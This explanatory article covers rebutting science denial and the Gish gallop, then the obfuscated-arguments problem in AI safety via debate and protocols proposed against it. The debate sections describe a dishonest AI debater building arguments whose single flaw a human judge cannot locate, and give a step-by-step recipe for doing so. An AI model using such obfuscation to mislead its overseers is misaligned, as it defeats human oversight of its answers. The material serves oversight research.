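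A written exchange has no limit on speaking time. Each side can look up the facts and answer every point, and readers can go back to check what someone said. In 1996 the law professor Phillip Johnson, a critic of evolution, and the biologist Kenneth Miller held a "cyber debate" of this kind on the website of the television series *NOVA*. The disadvantage is length. If every claim takes 50 words and every answer takes 225, the same ratio as in the earlier example, then 45 claims take up 2,250 words and the answers over 10,000. Many readers will stop long before the end, so it still helps to group the claims.

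### Experiments on answering science deniers

Schmid and Betsch tested some of these methods in six online experiments, published in 2019, with 1,773 participants in total. Participants heard or read a radio discussion in which a man argued against something scientists recommend. In five experiments this was vaccination against "dysomeria", a disease the researchers had made up. In the other it was action against climate change.

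The man made two arguments. In the vaccination experiments, he demanded that the vaccine be 100% safe and suggested that the health authorities weren't trustworthy. One group of participants heard no reply. A second heard an advocate for science give facts about the subject, which Schmid and Betsch call "topic rebuttal". A third heard the advocate expose the trick in the argument, which they call "technique rebuttal", and a fourth heard both. In the topic rebuttal to the demand for 100% safety, the advocate described how independent laboratories test each batch of the vaccine. In the technique rebuttal, the advocate pointed out that no medical product, not even aspirin, can be 100% safe. Participants rated their attitudes and intentions before and after the discussion.

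Both methods reduced the damage. Topic rebuttal improved attitudes by 0.21 standard deviations and intentions by 0.33, compared with discussions without it, and technique rebuttal improved both by 0.31. A difference of 0.3 is small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had heard the rebuttal would score better about 58% of the time. Using both methods together was not clearly better than using one.

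The man did the most damage when nobody replied. Compared with the groups that heard any kind of reply, the gap was 0.49 standard deviations for attitudes and 0.57 for intentions. Schmid and Betsch found no sign that replying backfired, even among American conservatives or people who distrusted vaccines. The man's arguments had the most effect on these groups, and replies helped them most, although the researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory. But in five of the six experiments, the debate left people less favourable overall, even when the advocate took part.

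Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, repeated the main result in three laboratory experiments, which showed mock television discussions to 887 people, mostly students. Replies again reduced the damage, though the evidence for an effect on intentions was borderline in the smallest experiment. A warning beforehand that broadcasters sometimes give both sides equal time when the evidence is lopsided also reduced the damage. Inviting five advocates against one denier made no reliable difference, even when all five spoke. In that version, the researchers divided the same arguments among the five, so the extra speakers added no extra points.

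Schmid and Werner (2023), in *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*, tested rebuttals of science denialism on social media in four experiments with 3,226 Americans. In the largest experiment, a polite reply improved attitudes to vaccination by 0.41 standard deviations compared with no reply, and a reply full of insults and capital letters still improved them by 0.32.

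A separate team in Vienna, Till, Niederkrotenthaler and Naderer (2025), tested critical comments in *Effects of a Video of Science Rejection by a Social Media Influencer*. Participants watched a four-minute video by a German YouTuber who calls science a lie, and some also saw comments beneath it that gave facts, attacked the speaker, or did both. None of these significantly changed the video's effect. But the video had little effect for the comments to counter, probably because most of the 470 participants already thought highly of science. The comments also came from other users rather than from an expert replying in the same discussion. The study therefore only weakly challenges the earlier results.

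None of Schmid's experiments tested a gallop. The denier made only a couple of arguments, and the advocate had time to answer them. The results show that answering is better than staying silent, but not how an audience reacts when someone answers ten points and leaves 35 unanswered. An experiment could test this by keeping the same ten answered claims and varying the number of unanswered ones.

### Refusing to debate

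Scott had turned down every invitation to a formal debate, and she advised scientists, "above all else, do no harm". She thought it mattered little if creationists called scientists cowards for refusing, because they would mostly be telling their own supporters. *A call for immediate action to increase COVID-19 vaccination uptake* describes guidance from the World Health Organization's European office that also advises against giving a vaccine denier centre stage but explains how to answer one.

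Others think scientists should take part in public debates. Skepticblog (2014) acknowledged the problem of the Gish gallop but argued that public confrontations have served science well, citing Thomas Huxley's 1860 clash with Bishop Samuel Wilberforce over evolution.

Schmid and Betsch's results support both positions, depending on whether the event goes ahead after a scientist refuses to take part. If it does, the audience hears the denier unopposed, which was the worst outcome in their experiments. If the refusal cancels the event, nobody hears the denier, which Schmid and Betsch consider better than a debate. Suppose support for vaccination would fall by four points after a debate and by ten after an unopposed speech. Refusing then does less harm than debating only if it has more than a 60% chance of stopping the event. A scientist therefore has more reason to accept an invitation from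 a national broadcaster that can easily find another guest than one to a church hall where the scientist is the main attraction.

### Telling a gallop from a long but sound case

Someone who has lost on the evidence can also accuse the other side of a Gish gallop. Suppose an auditor tells a charity's trustees that its treasurer approved 45 improper payments, and the treasurer, who has 15 minutes to reply, calls this a Gish gallop. He is right that he can't answer 45 points in that time. But he can make the accusation in three seconds, and the auditor may need an hour to show that every payment was improper.

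Scott's later wording makes this abuse easier. NCSE reports that in 2023 she described galloping as pouring out information, "accurate or not", that an opponent can't refute in the time available. By that definition, the auditor is galloping. *Gish gallop*, the history of the phrase, uses a separate term, "squid ink", for a torrent of accurate and relevant points. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. The treasurer needs more time to answer the auditor, while Gish's audience needed to know that many of his points were bad.

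The trustees could test the case fairly by drawing five of the 45 payments at random and giving each side three minutes on each payment. If only 22 of the auditor's 45 points were sound, all five would hold up only about 2% of the time, so if all five do, most of the case is probably sound. If several fail, the treasurer has good grounds for his complaint. Hasan's method of attacking the weakest claim can't distinguish a mostly sound case from a mostly unsound one, because an auditor with 44 sound points and one typing error would also fail.

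Whoever checks the sample should ask whether each point is true and whether it supports the conclusion. Scott's imaginary creationist, for example, could quote Gould accurately and still mislead the audience.

The speaker's behavior also helps distinguish a galloper from someone who honestly raises many points. An honest auditor who learns that one payment was legitimate removes it from her list, whereas a galloper moves on to the next point and reuses the refuted one before another audience. The auditor should also welcome a format that allows more time per point, because her points will hold up under scrutiny. The Institute for Creation Research turned down such a format, although people may refuse one for other reasons, such as cost or a dislike of the proposed topics.

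## What is the obfuscated arguments problem in AI debate?

With enough time, the galloper's opponent could refute all of his false claims. But in some false arguments, an opponent can't find the mistake even when she has plenty of time and is sure that the conclusion is wrong. Such an argument is one long piece of reasoning rather than a list of separate claims. Nearly every step is true, the conclusion depends on all of them, and even the debater who made the argument doesn't know which step is false.

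Such obfuscated arguments are a serious problem for AI debate, where an honest debater needs a flaw to show the judge.

### Physics debates at OpenAI

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people standing in for the AI systems. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes using questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. (It stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing.) Both debaters understood the physics, and one argued honestly for the right answer while the other argued for a wrong one. The judge knew less physics and had ten minutes to read the debate. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time.

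At first the debaters could write whatever they liked, and the dishonest debater often dodged questions or steered the discussion away from weak points. Debates didn't work reliably even with clever judges who spent about an hour on them. The team therefore introduced a recursive format. In each round, both debaters support their positions with a few short claims and object to each other's claims. One disputed claim then becomes the only subject of the next round. This continues until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle, and whoever wins that last round wins the debate.

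The recursive format works if the honest debater can steer towards the mistake. In a later version, debaters had to give up a small part of their score to choose the next topic. Barnes explained in an interview with AI safety podcast host Filan (2021) that an honest debater who knows where the mistake is will win these points back by exposing it. A dishonest debater facing a sound argument will keep losing points without finding a mistake.

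But sometimes the honest debater doesn't know where the mistake is. Barnes had this problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts out of two pipes. She was sure that without friction both jets must travel equally far, since otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. Her argument for the wrong answer used the Bernoulli principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to mean that one pipe had higher pressure than the other, and so would squirt water further. She was fairly sure that this argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the faulty step. The impossibility of perpetual motion rules out the conclusion without showing where any particular argument for it goes wrong.

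A judge might still have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing. But the team wanted one small claim to decide each debate, because they thought this was more likely to work in unfamiliar subjects than asking judges to compare two large arguments.

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. As far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying. Inattentive judges didn't explain the problem, since by then the team accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

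Irving and others had warned years earlier that debate might fail when finding the best reply takes too much computation. The new observation was that people could deliberately create this situation in ordinary language.

### A number that is hard to factor

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two huge primes. These primes are extremely hard to find, but mathematicians can show that the number is composite (not prime) without finding them. One such test uses the fact that for any prime *p* greater than 2, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by *p* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2¹⁴ by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, which shows that 15 isn't prime without finding its factors, 3 and 5.

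Suppose two debaters disagree about whether the number RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a test that shows it to be composite, then proves that the test is reliable. Her proof has two steps: that a lemma, or preliminary result, is true, and that the lemma implies the test never mistakes a prime for a composite number.

The dishonest debater also argues in two steps. He picks a number *X* and says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than *X* and none larger than *X*, so it has none at all. The example is exact if the debaters consider only numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048, a range that contains exactly one of its two prime factors. One of his two steps must be false. He chooses *X* so that, as far as either debater can tell, the factor is equally likely to be above or below it.

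The honest debater knows that one of the steps is false, but not which one. If she challenges the first step, her opponent splits the range below *X* into two parts and makes the same argument again. It takes about a thousand splits to reach a single number. Picking the correct part every time would amount to factoring RSA-2048. If she guesses instead, she will almost certainly end up in a part that contains no factor, where everything her opponent says is true.

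The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest debater's proof, saying that one of her steps is wrong but he doesn't know which. The exchange sounds the same whichever argument the judge examines, because in both cases one debater says a step is correct and the other says it is probably correct but might not be.

Barnes and Christiano don't think that this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could point out that the proof of her test is short enough that her opponent should be able to find any mistake in it, whereas nobody expects her to be able to find a factor. His failure to find a mistake is good evidence that there isn't one, but the judge can learn very little from her failure to find a factor. She can't always give this answer, because errors in real proofs can be hard to find. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any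 map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

### How to hide an error from yourself

Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe for building obfuscated arguments. A debater starts with the answer they have to defend, which may or may not be true. The debater then chooses a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it should be substantial enough to help the debater's case if it is false and the judge accepts it anyway. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer. If the opponent challenges either of these claims, the debater defends it the same way, with a new subclaim.

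The 50% probability hides the error. If a debater's answer is wrong, then either his subclaim is false or it doesn't imply his answer. His opponent needs to attack the subclaim if it is false and the inference if it is true, but at 50% she has to guess. Her chance of guessing right in ten successive rounds is 1 in 1,024. If each subclaim were instead 90% likely to be true, she could attack the inference every time and have about a 35% chance of being right in all ten. A lying debater therefore needs a steady supply of subclaims that his opponent can't assess.

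Formal logic shows that a liar can repeat this indefinitely. In logic, "A implies F" is false only if A is true and F is false. Let F be the false conclusion, and let A be a statement that both debaters consider 50% likely. The dishonest debater makes two claims:

(1) A is true.

(2) A implies F.

If A is true, (2) is false. If A is false, (1) is false and (2) is true. So exactly one of (1) and (2) is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

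To defend (1), he takes another statement, B, which is also 50% likely to be true. He claims that B implies A, and that "B implies A" implies A. If A is true, both claims are true. If A is false, the first claim is false when B is true, and the second is false when B is false. He can split (2) in the same way with a third statement, C. He then has four claims, exactly one of which is false, and each has a 25% chance of being the false one. After ten rounds of splitting, he has 1,024 claims, and still only one is false.

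The recipe requires subclaims related to the topic because a judge would get suspicious if A, B and C had nothing to do with it. Related subclaims are much harder to keep finding in a physics debate than in a logic exercise.

The dishonest debater also doesn't have to write out all 1,024 claims, because in a recursive debate he defends only the branch that the debate follows. Ten more rounds require ten more moves from him, but they multiply the number of places where the error could be by about a thousand, far more than Brandolini's tenfold ratio.

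### Why checking a few steps doesn't help

Suppose an argument has 100 independent steps, each 99% likely to be right. The probability that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A judge who finds every step convincing should still think the argument probably contains an error. To be 90% confident that all 100 steps are right, she would need to be about 99.9% sure of each.

The leaves of an argument are the claims at the bottom, which the judge assesses directly. If one of 1,000 leaves is false and she checks them at random, she has to check 950 for a 95% chance of finding it. Suppose she starts out thinking the argument is equally likely to be sound or to have exactly one false leaf. If she checks 100 leaves at random and all are true, her confidence that the argument is sound should rise from 50% to only about 53%. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from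 Google DeepMind, similarly describes the opponent of an obfuscated argument as unable to do better than random guessing.

The judge's own mistakes make this harder. Suppose she misjudges 1% of true leaves and 1% of false ones. If she checked all 1,000 leaves of an argument, she would reject about ten if the argument were sound and about eleven if it had one flaw. She could recheck the rejected leaves, but if they are hard to judge, she may make the same mistakes again.

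Random checks work much better against a Gish gallop, in which many of the points are bad, than against an obfuscated argument, which may have only one bad step that a sample will usually miss. But finding that step refutes the whole obfuscated argument, whereas a galloper can lose several points and carry on.

### Honest and dishonest objectors say the same thing

Now suppose the proponent is honest and needs a long argument to establish something true. A dishonest objector can claim that there must be an error somewhere but that he can't find it. An honest objector to an obfuscated argument would say the same thing.

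Barnes and Christiano drew argument trees for both cases. An argument tree has the answer at the top, and beneath each claim are the subclaims that together are supposed to imply it. The dishonest trees were about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The researchers saw no easy way to find the flaw without looking at every claim, and at the early branches they couldn't tell which half of the tree contained it.

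The honest trees were also long and depended on many claims all being true. One had about 30 claims when less than half of it had been worked out. The debaters gave a probability for each leaf, and their largest disagreement was between about 100% and 96%.

Disagreements that small can add up to a large one. If an argument needs 30 independent leaves to be true and each has a probability of 96%, the probability that all are true is 29%. The objector can therefore imply that a conclusion is probably unsupported without disputing any leaf by more than four percentage points. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a leaf to side with the honest debater on it, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect. They also conceded that in another honest tree, about icebergs, the honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one particular claim.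 She would have had to restructure that part of the argument, even though her answer was correct.

If nobody can find an error, the result depends on whom the judge believes by default. In 2019, the OpenAI team treated an argument as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it. This rule protects honest proponents from vague objections, but it also lets an obfuscated argument for a false claim succeed. The opposite rule stops the obfuscated argument, but it lets a dishonest objector defeat a long, sound argument just by saying it contains an error. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) accept this drawback. Their protocol rejects an argument, whether true or false, if its conclusion is too sensitive to small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims.

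The judge could also refuse to decide, but Barnes told Filan that she worried as much about dishonest debaters forcing draws as about them winning, because a method that always ends in a draw is useless.

Obfuscation helps a dishonest debater in whichever role the judge trusts by default, so it doesn't favour objectors or proponents in general. The physics debates can't separate the effects of the two roles, because the team had each debater both make a case and attack the other's. In the earlier debates, the team had noticed that things seemed to go worse when the honest debater could only attack a dishonest account than when the dishonest debater could only attack an honest one. That impression suggests an advantage for whoever sets out the framework, rather than for the objector, though the team did not test it separately.

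### Could a judge recognise an obfuscated argument?

A judge who rejects arguments that look artificial may reject honest ones along with obfuscated ones. Obfuscated arguments can look artificial because debaters usually don't come to believe things that way, but an honest expert's argument can too. She may have reached her answer with a shortcut she trusts from experience, which she then has to replace with many small steps that a layperson can follow.

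A reader of *Debate update* suggested that the honest debater could start a second debate about whether the first argument was obfuscated. The reply under the post called this the obvious next step, but warned that an expert may struggle to justify her suspicion to a judge. She may only be able to say that she has solved many physics problems and that this approach usually makes them messier. Similarly, Barnes said in her interview that in mechanics she might find an argument suspicious because it avoids a simpler one about energy, but in quantum physics she would have no idea which ways of arguing were reasonable.

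The evidence that judges can't recognise these arguments is fairly weak. Barnes said that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that debaters can build them at will. The team had written a number of them, looked them over, and concluded that someone could get good at this with practice. They also had not systematically shown the arguments to other experts, who might have found the flaws. The 2020 finding is therefore an informed judgement by a small group, based on a few physics questions. It establishes that the problem can arise outside mathematics, but not how often a dishonest debater would succeed.

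### What debate can still verify

Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument in a debate only if checking random steps would expose an error if there were one. Random checks can do this if the argument is small enough to check almost completely, or if it is robust, meaning that it must contain many flaws for its conclusion to be wrong.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the difference. Suppose we would accept a statistical assumption if most of the 99 published papers on it were correct and supported it. Alice says that 66 of them do. If most in fact do not, at least 17 of her 66 papers must be wrong or unsupportive, so Bob has about a one in four chance of finding one by checking a single paper at random, and a 96% chance if he checks ten. But if Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, one bad paper is enough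 to overturn the majority, and Bob may have to check 48 of the 50 for the same 96% chance of finding it.

Robust arguments also get harder to check when they have several layers. If each paper's correctness depends on another vote of the same kind, Bob's chance of tracing the error falls from one in four to one in sixteen. Li and colleagues prove that no debate rules can do substantially better if they use human judgement only as a "black box", asking people for verdicts without using any knowledge of how they reach them. So the large number of checks isn't just a defect of the rules the OpenAI team tried.

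The same limit appears in the theory of computation. The OpenAI team extended the PSPACE result of Irving and colleagues to NEXP, a class that contains all of PSPACE and includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano argue that if the debaters can run only quick procedures, a judge can trust only answers to problems in a much smaller class, MA. These problems have proofs of manageable length that the judge can check quickly using some random choices.

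In that case, a complicated debate may be unnecessary. Both debaters could write out their whole arguments, and an AI system trained to imitate a human checker could look for flaws in every step. This could verify arguments far too long for an unaided person to understand, as long as they are short compared with the amount of computation used to train the system.

Experts often can't spell out the full justification for what they know. A physicist may be justifiably 90% confident in an answer but unable to write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that justifies that confidence and that a layperson can check at every step. An AI system can be in the same position. It might rely on a rule of thumb because the rule worked throughout training. To defend the rule in a debate, it would have to show how well the rule did on all the training examples, and it probably hasn't kept a record of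 them.

Barnes and Christiano think many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither small nor robust enough for debate to verify. They suggest looking for kinds of argument in which debaters reliably find flaws, or for ways to decide when to trust what a system has learned from data without asking it to justify each conclusion step by step. For the second approach, they expect machine learning experiments or theoretical work to be more useful than further debates between people.

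## Can the rules of a debate remove the advantage?

The OpenAI team had dealt with several simpler kinds of cheating by changing the rules before they encountered obfuscated arguments. Later researchers tried to address obfuscation the same way, first by having debaters write out their whole argument and then by changing the objector's job.

### Rules against dodging, ambiguity and stalling

In an early debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked what would happen if the density of the ice varied. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a different question. Barnes and colleagues then introduced a recursive format that stops debaters from escaping by changing the subject. In each round, a debater gets 250 characters for two to four claims and another 250 for objections. Whoever made a claim must concede or challenge any objection to it, and only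 a challenged objection can become the next topic.

Claims this short are often ambiguous. Suppose the dishonest debater says that there are five primes up to 10, three of them up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. There are only four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. If "between 5 and 10" includes 5, both of his counts are right, but he has counted 5 twice. If it doesn't, his second count is wrong, because only 7 is left. He can wait to see whether the honest debater attacks the second count or the addition, and then choose the meaning that makes that part correct.

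The team's remedy was cross-examination. Whenever an AI debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is under attack. The honest debater attacks the count if the copy's answer leaves 5 out of the range, and the addition if the answer includes it. If several copies disagree, she shows the judge the contradiction. People can't be copied, so for human debates the team suggested questioning a teammate who has read the debate only up to that statement.

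When a randomly chosen debater picked each new topic, a dishonest debater could also stall by picking the same question on every turn, so that the debate never reached anything the judge could settle. Attaching a penalty to choosing the topic prevents this. If neither debater is willing to take the penalty, the debate ends.

Claims about probability required another rule. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the winner is whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore score debaters by the logarithm of that probability. Over 100 such claims, the dishonest debater gains about 2 points relative to the honest one on the 98 that are true and loses about 10.6 on the two that are false, so exaggerating lowers the total score.

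Each round also includes the question of which answer the claims support, so the honest debater can attack a misleading argument made entirely of true statements.

The team also worried that building a case and attacking one might not be equally easy, a known problem in policy debate. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, had raised this concern. So the 2019 rules gave each debater both jobs and had both debaters write at the same time. This is fair to the debaters, but it doesn't make the two jobs equally hard.

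None of these rules stops an obfuscated argument, because the debater who makes one doesn't need to dodge, equivocate, stall or exaggerate. He can state every step precisely, and his saved copies will all explain it the same way. The honest debater can accept a penalty to choose the next topic, but she doesn't know which one to choose. The rules also let her say that if one step is true then another must be false, which is correct but doesn't show the judge where the error is. If the debate ends on one of 1,024 steps, both debaters can say that this step is 99.9% likely to be true, and both get the same score.

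### Writing out the whole argument

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoided the problem by no longer splitting arguments up during the debate. In their protocol, doubly-efficient debate, the proponent writes out the complete argument as a series of steps that a person could judge one at a time. The objector names one step that she says is wrong. The judge looks only at that step and whatever it directly relies on, and whoever is right about the step wins the debate.

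If an argument has 10,000 steps and one of them is wrong, an honest objector can find the error by checking all 10,000, which is roughly as much work as carrying them out. The judge checks only one. More generally, if an argument takes *T* steps, the honest debater can win with computation roughly proportional to *T* log *T*, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with *T*. The protocol is "doubly" efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

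The rule also protects honest proponents. A dishonest objector has to identify a specific step as wrong, and can't just say that there must be an error somewhere in 10,000 steps. If the argument is sound, the judge will find that the step he named is correct.

People often disagree about whether a step is right, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also designed a version that uses probabilities. In their example, an AI system reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study and predicts that three quarters of people would say the study has a clear flaw. If the objector disputes this, a group of people look at the study, and the system wins if about three quarters of them agree it is flawed.

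This version works only if small errors in such predictions have little effect on the conclusion. Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question. Recording one answer wrongly changes the share of people saying yes by 0.1 percentage points, but it always changes whether the number of yes answers is odd or even. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number *K*. If every prediction is off by at most some amount, the probability of the final answer can be off by at most *K* times that amount.

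The number of human judgements grows with the square of *K* and doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but it can still be large. With the constants in the published protocol, settling one dispute would take about 20 million judgements even when *K* is 1. Proofs of this kind often use far larger constants than are needed in practice, so the result is best read as showing what is possible in principle. The team also used Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to check the theorem for a slightly different protocol.

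The main drawback of doubly-efficient debate is the length of the arguments it requires. A system that proposes a change to a large program would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about the protocol, explains that this can be impractical because an AI system may have learned shortcuts that let it answer a question in relatively few steps, none of which a person could judge. If an answer takes 1,000 such steps, and each needs another 1,000 steps to justify it to a person, the full argument has a million steps.

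Justifying only the step that the objector disputes would take 2,000 steps instead of a million, but it brings back obfuscation. The objector has to choose among 1,000 steps that people can't judge, and she may not be able to judge them either.

The post suggests letting the opponent test whether the proponent can do what he claims. In the factoring example, he claims to know that a huge number has no factor in any of the ranges he lists. She can multiply two large primes and ask a fresh copy of him which range contains a factor of the result. Because she chose the primes, she knows the answer and can prove it if he bluffs.

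For some problems, nobody can prepare a test like this. Bitcoin miners, for example, search for an input that a scrambling function turns into a particular kind of output. Whoever sets such a puzzle has no quicker way to solve it than the same search. A reader of the post also pointed out that the fresh copy could answer "I don't know". The reply conceded that they didn't know how to define when two problems are similar enough for that answer to count against him, but said they had found a different protocol with better properties.

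### Making the proponent find the objector's mistake

Under the earlier rules, an honest objector had to say which step was wrong. In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025 and revised in July 2026, the objector (called the estimator, or Bob) only has to say how likely each step is to be right. The proponent (called the prover, or Alice) must then find a mistake in those probabilities.

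Suppose Alice claims that a program is safe to release, and Bob says this is 40% likely. Alice begins the round by saying whether his 40% is too low, too high or about right, and here she says it is too low. She then splits her claim into subclaims, for example that the program handles bad input correctly and that it never runs out of memory. If both are true, the program is safe to release.

Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers. Say he thinks that there is a 70% chance that both subclaims are true, a 20% chance that only the one about bad input is true, and a 10% chance that only the one about memory is true. These numbers imply that the program is 70% likely to be safe, but he said 40% before. Alice predicted that 40% was too low, so she gains 0.3 points on average and Bob loses 0.3. If she had said that it was too high, she would have lost 0.3 points instead. (In practice,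 the rules draw one combination at random using Bob's probabilities and score the result, which comes to the same thing on average.)

Alice then picks one of the subclaims for the next round. If she picks the one about memory, the round starts from the 80% probability Bob gave it. The process repeats until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge. If Alice says that Bob's 80% is too low, she gains 0.2 points if the person finds the claim true and loses 0.8 if the person finds it false.

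If Bob had kept to his 40%, for instance by giving a 40% chance that both subclaims were true, Alice would have gained nothing from the first split. She would have had to look for his mistake further down.

These rules remove most of the benefit of hiding an error. Suppose Alice's claim is false, and she splits it into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, but neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and says that exactly one is false, which is consistent with his view that Alice's claim is false. Whichever subclaim she picks is probably true, in which case Bob is off by only 0.1. If she hides the error again by splitting that subclaim into ten, he gives each new one a 99% chance of being true, and he is probably off by only 0.01.

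Alice can't gain from even these small errors. If she says that 90% is too low and a person checks the subclaim, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the tenth time, so she averages zero. Bob is like a bookmaker whose odds are fair given what everybody knows, so a gambler without inside information can't expect to make money from him. Under the 2020 rules, by contrast, an honest objector who had to guess twice, each time among ten subclaims, would have found the error only one time in a hundred.

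Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to reviewing code. A reviewer often can't find a bug but can tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests of those parts. Alice therefore has to provide enough tests to show that the program probably works, even if Bob doubts any one of them.

### Stability

A dishonest estimator can use Bob's method against a true claim. Suppose Alice has a sound argument with 30 steps that must all be right. Bob says that her conclusion is certainly false, that exactly one step is wrong, and that each step is equally likely to be the wrong one. His numbers are consistent. If a person checks a step and finds it correct, this shows only that Bob's estimate for that step was off by 1/30, or about 0.03, although he was completely wrong about the conclusion.

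The protocol prevents this only if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number, ρ (rho). An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever the probability of each subclaim is off by at most ε, the probability of getting the conclusion wrong is at most ρ × ε. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

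Their example is the claim that most published studies show that a drug works. Suppose 40 out of 60 studies do. If 10 of those 40 had serious flaws, only 30 would be left, which is not a majority. To say that there is certainly no majority, Bob has to doubt at least 10 of the 40 studies. If he spreads his doubt evenly, he has to give each of the 40 at least a 1 in 4 chance of being flawed. An error of 1/4 about each study can produce an error of 1 about the conclusion, so ρ is 4. If Bob is off by at most 1% on each study, he can be off by at most 4% on the conclusion. For the argument with 30 essential steps, ρ is 30.

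The scoring uses this difference to catch a lying estimator. At the start of the debate, Alice gets a small reward if Bob agrees with her answer. In a debate with only one split, the reward is 1/ρ², which is 1/16, or about 0.06 points, if ρ is 4. Bob avoids losing that amount by denying a true claim. But in the drug example he must then give some sound study at least a 25% chance of being flawed. Alice picks that study, a person confirms that it is sound, and Bob loses at least 0.25 points. With the 30-step argument he loses only about 0.03 points, so he still does better by lying.

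In longer debates, each round counts ρ times as much as the one before. Bob may gain points from lying in early rounds, but he loses more when Alice catches him later.

The first preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning how likely a subclaim is given the answers to others. This caused an error in its main theorem. The corrected definition uses the overall probability of each subclaim. In the 30-step example, Bob gives each step a 97% chance of being right overall, but a 0% chance if the other 29 are right. Three researchers who are now among the paper's authors found and fixed the error.

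### What the theorem guarantees

The corrected theorem has two parts. Let *V* be Alice's total score, *q* the number of subclaims in each split, *d* the number of times the debate splits a claim, and E the average over many debates.

Completeness says that an honest prover can do well. If she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, then she has a strategy that ensures

E[*V*] ≥ 1/ρᵈ⁺¹

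whatever the estimator does, and however much computing power he has. Each of the two conditions may fail on a small share of questions, and the guarantee then covers the rest.

Soundness says that a dishonest prover can't do equally well. For any strategy she uses, there is an estimator who limits her average score to

E[*V*] ≤ (probability that her answer is correct)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η (eta) is a margin that can be as small as we like, at a cost in computing. This part doesn't require the argument to be stable.

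With ρ set to 4 and a single split, an honest prover can get at least 0.0625 points per debate. A prover who answers correctly only 60% of the time gets at most 0.0375 plus η. If η is well below 0.025, the difference between these two figures, training a prover to score more points also trains her to answer correctly.

Making η small is expensive. The estimator's computing cost grows at most in proportion to

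*q* × 8^*q* × *n* × *d*²/η²

where *n* is the length of the question and the unit of cost is roughly one use of the prover. Halving η makes the cost four times as large, and each additional subclaim multiplies it by more than eight. The part of the formula that depends on *q* is 128 for two subclaims and about 10.7 billion for ten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that *q* is a small fixed number. The formula is an upper limit, and they don't know how much less would be enough.

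The limit on *q* is awkward because the protocol saves the most work when *q* is much larger than ρ. Suppose every split produces nine subclaims, six of them are true, and the conclusion needs a majority. Overturning the conclusion would require two of the six to fail, so ρ is 3. In a debate with five splits, an objector who picked subclaims at random under the older rules would find a single hidden flaw about once in 9⁵, or 59,049, debates. With prover-estimator debate, developers would need on the order of 3⁵, or 243, debates to get a useful training signal. But when *q* is 9, 8^*q* is about 134 million.

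The theorem also shows only that a good enough estimator exists. The proof starts with an estimator who considers every combination of answers equally likely, adjusts his probabilities whenever Alice could tell them from the truth, and shows that a limited number of adjustments is enough. Nobody can carry out this procedure, because each adjustment requires knowing the true answers. In practice, developers would have to train an estimator and hope that it learned to give equally good probabilities.

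Even with a good estimator, the guarantee covers only average scores, so a judge may still get individual debates wrong. The guarantee also assumes that people judge the final claims correctly. If they share a mistaken belief about one, a prover can score points by agreeing with them.

### Which true arguments the rules reject

Prover-estimator debate puts the burden of proof on the proponent. A true claim is sure to succeed only if the argument for it is stable, while a false claim fails either way. For some problems, the prover may be unable to find a stable argument, and the protocol then rejects her correct answer even if both debaters know it is correct.

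Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that the protocol can't distinguish a sound unstable argument from an unsound one, and that accepting both would be dangerous. They add that we should be suspicious of conclusions that depend very precisely on many imprecise judgements. An honest prover also needs only one stable argument, however many unstable ones exist, and training should teach her to look for it.

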